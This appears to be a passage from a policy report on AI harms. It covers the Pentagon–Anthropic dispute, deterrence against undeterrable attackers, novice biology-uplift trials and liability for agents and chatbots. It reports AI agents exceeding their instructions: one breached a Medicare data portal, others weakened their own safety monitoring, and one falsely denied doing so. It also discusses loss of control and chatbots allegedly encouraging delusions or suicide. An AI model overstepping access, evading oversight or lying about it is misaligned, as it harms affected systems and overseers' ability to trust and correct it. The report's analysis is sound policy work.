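The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. An official said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone the company to ask for an exception, which would be hard to do in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon was also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Anthropic later said it had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

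In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. He argues that current AI is not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. He also says surveillance law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

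Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. The company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut down a model already in service. This makes the Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown less justified, but it also means the limits protected people only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour them.

Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, ruling that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose its own supplier.

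On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority saw a risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and held that the law does not require a bad motive. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

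The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, when OpenAI made its own deal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, an official told MeriTalk.

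Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court mentioned evidence that the refusal may also have helped the company, including Amodei's remark that its app had risen to second place in the app store. Some customers may have been rewarding the company for its safeguards, although the publicity alone could have brought in new users.

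A private customer that dislikes a safeguard can only stop buying the product, but in this dispute the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

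## When the harm comes from a few undeterred people, or from no one's intention

Demand-side levers work best on people and organizations with something to lose, such as a hospital that pays for its mistakes or a teenager who fears a visit from the police. They are much weaker against someone willing to die in an attack. They also have no obvious target when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended.

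### People whom no penalty will stop

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. Nearly everyone would leave it alone, but he argues that in a large population a few people would use it out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what happened. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks they could plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

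Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. For most crimes, the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, but neither does much to deter the few who would use such a technology to do harm.

Persuasion does little better in his account. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. One would be enough if each could kill billions, but it might take thousands if each could kill a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the four orders of magnitude between 1 and 10,000, halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 7.5 per cent of that range, and so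 changes the outcome in only about 7.5 per cent of cases. The even spread is a guess, and Bostrom leaves open whether anyone will ever invent something so destructive.

Bostrom's argument also counts against supply-side levers. He considers censorship a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover a dangerous idea, and restricting materials fails if they are already everywhere. His general solution is policing that can intercept anyone who starts to prepare an attack. In the most extreme version he describes, everyone wears a camera around the neck. He explicitly leaves the drawbacks for others to discuss, and they include the same concentration of power that critics fear from a global regime for chips. While a technology is still hard to use, he sees more promise in narrow measures such as vetting the people who work in certain laboratories.

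Fines and damages have a similar limit as deterrents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a paper on accidents, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they cannot pay more than they own. In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1985) applies the same reasoning to crime, where the fine needed to deter an offender may exceed everything the offender has. The law can threaten prison instead, but someone who would get life in prison for killing ten people cannot get a longer sentence for killing a million.

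### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups want to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Eight are casual, with a 0.1 per cent chance of success each, and two are committed, with a 10 per cent chance each. The chance that all ten fail is 0.999⁸ × 0.9², or about 80.4 per cent, which leaves a 19.6 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

| Policy | Chance of at least one attack |
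|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6% |
| Deter all eight casual groups | 19.0% |
| Halve every group's chance of success | 10.1% |
| Arrest one of the two committed groups in time | 10.7% |

Deterring the casual groups removes 80 per cent of the would-be attackers but hardly any of the risk. Halving every group's chance of success, for instance by restricting a model or material they all need, removes nearly half the risk.

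The last row shows that the example counts against deterrence more than against demand-side levers in general. An arrest stops a committed group that no threat would have deterred, and in this example it achieves almost as much as halving everyone's chances. Committed groups may also be easier to catch, because they buy more equipment and spend longer preparing. Police can make such an arrest only if preparing an attack is a crime.

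Restrictions can also miss the groups that matter most. A filter that confuses beginners may not stop a trained biologist. If the filter halved the chances of the casual groups alone, the total would fall only to 19.3 per cent.

The result also depends on how skilled each group is. If the committed groups had only a 1 per cent chance each, the total risk would be 2.8 per cent, and deterring the casual groups would cut it by more than a quarter, to 2.0 per cent. If the committed groups are as capable as before but AI raises each casual group's chance to 2 per cent, the total risk rises to 31.1 per cent, and deterring the casual groups brings it back to 19.0 per cent. Deterrence therefore becomes more valuable if AI makes casual groups more dangerous.

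### How much does AI help a novice?

The evidence on biological weapons is mixed, and the best laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus.

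Only four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

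*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that bad advice partly explained this result, which some people took as confirmation that AI cannot replace hands-on skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed one planning step, but only 29 of them went on to use a workable plan in the laboratory. Twelve people succeeded at that task, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

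AI already helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which means many novices were not getting the models' best answers. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

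Developers also run their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that gave novices five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either the company's model or a rival's. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

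Even a real skills barrier may be lower than it looks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their claim is informed opinion based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than a test result.

Trials with novices also provide little evidence about people who are already trained. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its Claude model for worrying biological research. In the worked example, a trained scientist who wanted to do harm would belong with the committed groups.

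### Stopping attackers who cannot be deterred

A RAND study published in August 2026 sorts these attackers into six profiles, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The profiles range from a lone individual with few resources to a state whose AI and biology nearly match America's. Groups driven by ideology are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. States are hard to block but easier to deter, because other countries can threaten their territory and government.

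Restrictions on information and materials, including the screening of DNA orders, make most sense against small groups, while threats of retaliation make most sense against states. RAND proposes nine overlapping defences, because an attacker who gets past one may fail at the next. It also recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, since a pattern may be visible only when they are combined. The study covers only events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. ScholarPeer reports that several of the defences weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build.

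RAND also treats preparation for an outbreak as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, which means convincing attackers that they will fail. Preparation is the second kind. People who are ready to die for a cause, and whom no prison sentence would deter, may still not want to die in a failed attack. Good vaccines and fast detection could therefore discourage them, although they might choose another weapon instead, such as a bomb. A bombing would still be terrible, but it would not spread from person to person.

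### Agents that exceed their instructions

In the cases so far, somebody wanted to do harm. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also do harm that nobody intended. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most of the cases dated from May or June.

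In June one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so when asked. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

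Punishing whoever gave those routine instructions would achieve very little. They did not want the result and probably could not have predicted it, so a penalty could only make people warier of using agents at all, which would reduce good uses about as much as bad ones.

Criminal law may not make anyone liable either, since many offences require intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and there might still be nobody to hold liable.

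Developers are a much better target. A government can find them, and they can change how an agent behaves for every customer at once. It could require them to test agents in isolation from the internet, keep records of what agents do, and shut down agents that stray from their tasks. It could also require them to notify the owner of an affected system within days. This would not have prevented the Medicare breach, but Australia would have known about it in June.

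The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and about three weeks later the European Commission began asking developers about their safety practices. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly received such requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, disagrees about its enforcement and says companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. Scientific advisers want closer oversight of models that companies use internally.

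### Loss of control

In the most extreme case, an AI system would act against the wishes of everyone responsible for it and nobody could stop it. Bernardi and colleagues note that such a system might not have a user. Without a user, demand-side levers would have nobody to act on.

Suing the developer afterwards would not work well either. No company could pay for a catastrophe, and liability beyond its total assets would not make it more careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that rules set in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when those responsible could not pay in full or might never be sued. Both are likely here. But companies often understand the risks of AI better than the regulator does, which favors lawsuits. A government could partly address this by making developers disclose what they know before it decides what to require.

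Loss of control could also be gradual. One company lets an AI system choose its suppliers because that is cheaper, another lets one decide whom to hire, and after enough such decisions people may no longer be able to take back control, without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes a similar case in which many people each do a little damage for a small gain. He thinks appeals to altruism would fail because half the world's population might be tempted by a saving worth less than 1 per cent of their income.

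That suggests persuasion may not work well, but penalties could work fairly well. People who would do something to gain 1 per cent of their income would probably stop if it cost them 2 per cent. Demand-side levers could therefore work far better against gradual loss of control than against the apocalyptic residual. It is hard, though, to decide which decisions are too important to hand over to AI, and to persuade other countries to draw the line in a similar place.

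### Deployers who grant too much access

Supporters of demand-side levers can reasonably reply that even if the user didn't want the harm an agent caused, somebody often chose to give the agent more access than it needed. Businesses that do this are easy to find and usually care about money, so penalties should influence them. Bernardi and colleagues list limiting an AI system's access to key resources as one way to avoid harm.

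Suppose a business saves $20,000 a year by giving an agent access to all its systems. With full access, there is a 3 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $5 million of damage to other people. With limited access, the chance is 2 per cent. Limiting access prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year at a cost of $20,000, so a business that has to pay for any damage will limit access.

A business with only $1 million may keep full access if it is liable for every accident, because limiting access reduces its expected payments by only 1 per cent of $1 million, or $10,000. The result changes if the business is liable only when it has been careless and a court would regard full access as careless. Limiting access then frees it from liability altogether, which saves it 3 per cent of $1 million, or $30,000. Shavell showed in 1986 that, more generally, when those responsible cannot pay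 in full, a negligence rule gives them a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does.

This complicates the comparison of the two bills in Congress. Making developers pay even when they took reasonable care, as Lori Trahan proposes, should work well for the largest companies. A clear standard of care could work better for small developers. Courts or regulators would first have to define reasonable care for agents, which might include getting a person's approval before an agent deletes records or moves money.

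Penalties for granting excessive access do not help, however, when an agent gets into a system that its operator had no right to open, as in Australia. Deployers also rely on the developer to tell them how often an agent oversteps its instructions. Where the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the cases it published, one company has the responsibilities of both developer and deployer.

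### Chatbots that harm their own users

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

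Prosecutors can charge a user who attacks someone else, but in most of the alleged cases the user is the victim. Threatening to punish people who confide in a chatbot about suicide would be cruel, and it might stop some of them from seeking help anywhere.

Helping users is a more promising demand-side lever. A chatbot could direct someone in crisis to a helpline, much as the warnings about CSAM direct people to counselling. As with those warnings, somebody would have to check whether the people who clicked were better off afterwards.

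Age limits act on both supply and demand, because they require the supplier to exclude some of its customers. Suppose a service has 9 million adult users and 1 million children. A check that recognises 90 per cent of the children and mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for children would leave 100,000 children with full access and make 450,000 adults prove their age. Both kinds of error would do less harm if the service gave children a more cautious version of the chatbot instead of banning them. Neither approach protects adults whose delusions a chatbot encourages.

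Demand for safer products ought to be stronger here than in the hospital case, since the people who choose the product are also the people it may harm. But they cannot easily tell which chatbot is safer, and someone who is losing touch with reality may well prefer the one that agrees with them. Parents and schools are better placed to choose, but they would need comparable test results from every developer. A government could require developers to publish them.

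Developer liability is better suited to these harms than to a pandemic, because a large developer can afford the damages in each case and records of the conversations may survive as evidence. Causation will be harder to establish, since some of the people harmed were probably already ill or in crisis. A developer could also respond to lawsuits by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, which would protect the company but abandon users who had nobody else to talk to. Courts and regulators can reduce that danger by judging how a chatbot responds to a person in distress, instead of rewarding developers for avoiding the subject.
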